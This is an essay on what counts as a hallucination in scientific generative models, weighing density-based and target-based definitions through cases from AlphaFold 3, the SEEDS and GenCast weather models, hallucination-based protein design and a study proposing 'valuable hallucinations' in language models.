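Novelty alone doesn't show that an output is an error. In research, nobody may know the right answer when a model produces its output, and a good result can look as unfamiliar as a bad one. *Scaffolding protein functional sites using deep learning* describes a method that builds a new protein around the few amino acids that carry out a protein's function. Like a recombination error, the result puts a known part in surroundings where it has never occurred, but it may work. The patch mosaics that image models produce also include both realistic new pictures and three-legged trousers.

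### Unusual outputs and wrong outputs

Rathkopf objects that definitions based on probability density, such as the one Aithal and colleagues use for images, can't distinguish mistakes from discoveries. Either can fall between two known groups, so a filter that removes every output in that gap removes both. Researchers use data as evidence about something else, such as proteins or the weather, and their instruments and choices shape what the data contain. Rathkopf therefore judges outputs against the target, the thing under study, rather than against the data.

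The objection is stronger against the filter than against the formula. The formula uses the true distribution q, not the training sample. If q covers all proteins in nature, a natural protein that nobody has observed has a positive probability under q, but a filter built from known examples might still discard it. The formula also fails for a protein that no organism makes, because q is zero however well the protein works.

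Density also fails in the other direction, since a false output can look entirely ordinary.

| | Like known examples | Unlike known examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right | A hand with five fingers | A new protein that folds as designed |
| Wrong | The chemist's birthday given as 3 March | A six-fingered hand |

A density threshold separates the columns of this table, whereas a researcher needs to separate the rows.

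### Three conditions

Rathkopf defines a hallucination in scientific work as an output that meets three conditions:

1. It misrepresents its target, given how the relevant community normally reads outputs of that kind.
2. The misrepresentation is unintentional.
3. The model introduced it and did not copy it from the training data or the input.

Rathkopf illustrates the role of reading with a website that shows computer-generated cats. Such a picture misrepresents the world if we read it as a photograph, because that cat doesn't exist, but it is accurate if we read it as an illustration of what cats look like. The requirement that the error be unintentional excludes idealisations, such as a physicist's frictionless surface, which researchers introduce on purpose and allow for.

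Under this definition, a hallucination is still a hallucination even when someone recognises it. A model can therefore keep making errors without misleading anyone, as long as its users can remove or discount them. So Rathkopf assesses the reliability of the whole workflow, including its checks, rather than that of the model alone.

### Are such errors inevitable?

Rathkopf gives two arguments that they are, one of which concerns the amount of data. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences of 100 amino acids, and no realistic training set could show which of them are genuine possibilities. A model that goes beyond its examples has to produce outputs in regions that the data hardly constrain, and some of these outputs will be wrong.

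This argument is plausible but not a proof, because the number of possible outputs doesn't determine how much data a learner needs. In the parity puzzle, one example was enough for a learner that only had to choose between an even rule and an odd rule, and one would be enough for strings of any length. The argument therefore also needs a premise about how little information the model has about its subject. Such premises are explicit in the proofs about innovation and missing mass.

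The other argument is geometric. A model that interpolates between separate regions of real data can produce outputs in the gaps. Rathkopf says only that this can happen. Tanielian and colleagues prove that it must happen for continuous generators, but the error rate their theorem guarantees for diffusion models may be negligible. Neither argument shows that errors must be common. The case for judging workflows rests only on the fact that the models scientists use still make errors, whether or not those errors are inevitable.

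### Invented structure in AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and of the complexes they form with other molecules. Many proteins have intrinsically disordered regions, which take no single stable shape. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report that the model may still generate plausible structure in these regions. They attribute this to its diffusion model, which AlphaFold 2 did not have. A diffusion model produces sharp local detail even when the positions of the parts are uncertain.

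AlphaFold 3 also learned the parts before the whole. Its accuracy within single chains reached 97% of its maximum in the first 20,000 training steps, while its accuracy where two proteins meet took 60,000 steps to reach the same share of its maximum.

To reduce the invented structure, Abramson and colleagues added predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model to the training data. That model usually draws disordered regions as long, loose loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same. A loop is also inaccurate, because the region has no fixed shape, but biologists can recognise it as a sign of disorder, whereas they would read a compact fold as a prediction of the region's actual structure. This supports Rathkopf's view that misrepresentation depends partly on how people read an output.

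AlphaFold 3 has two checks for the remaining errors. It normally generates 25 candidate structures and ranks them. The ranking penalises overlapping atoms and favours structures with more surface exposed to the surrounding liquid, because disordered regions tend to be loose. A separate part of the network, trained to predict errors, gives each atom a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. According to Abramson and colleagues, invented regions typically get very low scores.

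Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, tested the scores on 72 mostly disordered proteins from DisProt, a database of experimental findings. They treated a score above 70 as a prediction of order and a lower score as a prediction of disorder. The predictions disagreed with the database for 32% of residues, the amino-acid units of a protein. Some of these residues, 10% of the total, were in regions known to change structure in some conditions, for instance by folding when they bind to another molecule. Gopalan and Narayanan called the other 22% hallucinations.

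That figure doesn't measure how often AlphaFold 3 invents structure. The test counts a disordered region as correct if it gets a low score, even when the model draws a compact fold there. It also counts a real structure that the model draws accurately as a hallucination if the score is low, although only the score is wrong. For 45 of the proteins, the database had no information about structural changes, so some of the "hallucinated" regions may fold in the right conditions. The study does show that some disordered regions get high scores, and a user who relied on the scores would miss those errors.

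Another of the model's errors fits the definition of a recombination error more closely. Proteins called E3 ubiquitin ligases are open when alone, and researchers have seen them closed only when bound to another molecule. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form in both cases. The closed form and the unbound state both exist, but they don't occur together.

### Impossible weather in SEEDS

Weather forecasters run many forecasts for the same day and estimate the chance of rain, for example, from the share that predict it. *SEEDS* (Li, Carver and colleagues, 2023) describes a diffusion model that reduces the computation needed by taking two forecasts from a conventional physics-based system and generating hundreds more.

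Each forecast represents one way the weather might turn out, so it isn't a hallucination merely because it doesn't come true. Rathkopf argues that it is one if it shows a state the atmosphere could not be in. The example is hydrostatic balance, the near-equality between the upward force from air pressure and the weight of the air. Because warm air is less dense, a warm layer must be thicker than a cold one to produce the same drop in pressure:

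thickness = (R·T / g) · ln(p₁ / p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at the bottom and top of the layer, T is its mean temperature in kelvins with a small correction for moisture, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and R is the gas constant for dry air. The layer between 850 and 500 hectopascals (hPa) is about 4,190 metres thick at 270 K and 4,350 metres at 280 K. A forecast that gave this layer a temperature of 280 K and a thickness of 4,190 metres would contain two ordinary values that can't both be right.

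Li and colleagues compared SEEDS with a simple model that draws each variable at each place separately. The simple model got the individual distributions about right but lost the relations between places and between variables. SEEDS reproduced these relations well in their comparisons, but they acknowledge in the published version, *Generative emulation of weather forecast ensembles with diffusion models*, that their tests can't rule out hallucinations in individual forecasts.

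The violation Rathkopf describes is therefore possible, but nobody has observed it in SEEDS. It would also be hard to observe, because SEEDS produces only eight variables, which include temperatures near the ground and at 850 hPa but no temperatures higher up. A checker couldn't calculate the mean temperature of the layer up to 500 hPa, so only gross violations would be visible.

Rathkopf argues that generating many forecasts limits the harm from impossible ones, as long as these are neither too common nor too similar. One impossible forecast among 512 changes an estimated probability by at most 0.2 percentage points. But this protection is weaker for rare events, which are a main reason for generating so many forecasts. An event with a 1% chance should appear in about five of the 512, and five impossible forecasts that also showed it would double the estimate. The developers checked the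 estimated probabilities of extreme events against a year of weather records, which should reveal errors if they are frequent enough.

Removing every unusual forecast would be worse. A week before the extreme heat in Lisbon on 14 July 2022, none of the 31 conventional forecasts predicted temperatures as high as those that occurred. SEEDS started from two of them and generated 16,384 forecasts, whose range covered the event much better. A filter that kept only forecasts resembling the conventional ones would have discarded those closest to what happened.

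### From knowledge to a formula

Rathkopf's definition is harder to apply than a density threshold because it isn't a formula and requires independent knowledge of the target. Rathkopf accepts that without such knowledge, it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow. The definition also depends on conventions of reading, so two communities could identify different hallucinations in the same outputs.

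Definitions based on data have the advantage that a computer can apply them without anyone's judgement, as in Aithal and colleagues' experiments with artificial data. Their detector also needs no theory of hands or proteins. For most scientific subjects, however, the density is as unknown as the right answer, so the advantage is smaller in practice. A low density may still be a good reason to examine an output more closely.

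Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in their research on weather models, *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts*. They use a formula from physics to calculate how thick each atmospheric layer in a forecast should be, given its temperature and humidity, and compare the result with the forecast thickness. They then use weather records from 2000 to 2015 to set a limit, allowing an average discrepancy equivalent to about 16 metres, 9% above the largest value in those records.

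They then ran FourCastNet 3, a probabilistic weather model, for months by feeding its forecasts back into it. In all 20 runs, the discrepancy passed the limit at least 58 days before the model broke down. When it passed the limit, global mean temperatures were typically still within about 0.1 °C of the observed values. In another set of 40 runs, correcting the imbalance and limiting some extreme winds and temperatures kept every run stable for two years, whereas every uncorrected run failed. GenCast, a diffusion model like SEEDS, also passed the limit in a long run. So the incoherence Rathkopf describes does occur in generative weather models, at least when people run them for much longer than the two weeks or so they were designed for.

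Developers can also use this knowledge in training. *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance* (2025) reports that adding the constraint reduced the imbalance and substantially improved some forecasts at lead times of about seven days or more.

But such a test detects only violations of the law it encodes. In a long run, another model, Pangu, cooled at every height and lost most of the Arctic's seasonal temperature cycle. Its layers became thinner as they cooled, so they stayed in hydrostatic balance and the test detected no error. A better score also may not mean a more realistic forecast. In *PhysMetrics.Weather*, Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) found that AI forecasts were closer to hydrostatic balance than the reference record was, which they interpret as a sign that the models had smoothed away real detail.

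Errors can also affect every forecast in a set. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* summarises a study by Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon, who examined a year of GenCast forecasts. The forecasts did well on the usual measures, but at scales below about 400 kilometres their winds had the statistical properties of random noise. Kim and Yoon found the same pattern in four versions of GenCast and in a European model. Generating more forecasts doesn't help, because they all share the fault. It may hardly matter for predicting next week's temperature, but it blurs the edges of the jet stream.

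### Hallucination as a design method

In protein design, "hallucination" is a method for finding new proteins. Researchers give a random sequence of amino acids to a network that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. They then change the sequence step by step, keeping changes that make the predicted structure clearer or closer to what they want. *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes* dates the method to 2020 and reports that, in laboratory tests, 62 of 129 designs were soluble and had the predicted kind of structure.

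Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, used it to design proteins made of several identical chains. They determined the crystal structures of seven designs, which differed from the predictions by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. All seven differed considerably from previously known structures. Under Rathkopf's definition, a design that folds differently from its prediction is a hallucination, because the prediction misrepresents how that sequence behaves. These successful designs are therefore not hallucinations.

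A good design and a bad one can look equally convincing before laboratory testing. Researchers can judge designs by the network's confidence, but the search is meant to increase that confidence and may do so by exploiting the network's mistakes. *De novo design of high-affinity binders of bioactive helical peptides* mentions this hazard and calls the results adversarial sequences. Checking designs with other software helps. In *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets*, the researchers checked roughly 28,000 designs with three programs, and 21,021 passed.

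Rathkopf discusses the philosopher Eamon Duede's view that AI suggests hypotheses and testing justifies them. Experiments did settle which of the 129 proteins worked. But even on this view, researchers also need a reliable way to choose which sequences to make, because no laboratory can test 10¹³⁰ of them.

### Should we keep some hallucinations?

Chen and Wang (2025), in *Valuable Hallucinations*, propose keeping those errors of language models that might prove useful. If p is the set of statements that are true now and q the set of those that could be made true, the valuable hallucinations are

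¬p ∩ q

or statements that are not true but could become so. Their examples include plans for a building that doesn't exist yet.

This definition is too broad. An invented paper by Ames on tides would qualify, because Ames could still write it, but a reader who looked for it now would find nothing. The building plans contain no error unless the model presents the building as real. Chen and Wang also count a model's detailed account of "CCCC formulas" in chemistry, which do not exist, because it might inspire new research. It might, but a student could mistake it for established chemistry. If the model had labelled the account as speculation, it could still inspire research without misrepresenting anything.

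Chen and Wang asked the language model Qwen2.5 450 questions, first plainly and then with instructions to explain its reasoning, state its confidence and cite relevant information. The number of hallucinations fell from 124 to 101. Chen and Wang judged eight to be valuable in each case, so the valuable share rose from 6.5% to 7.9% only because the total fell. The model's stated confidence had almost no correlation with the quality of its answers (r = 0.009), so users could not rely on it to decide which answers to check.
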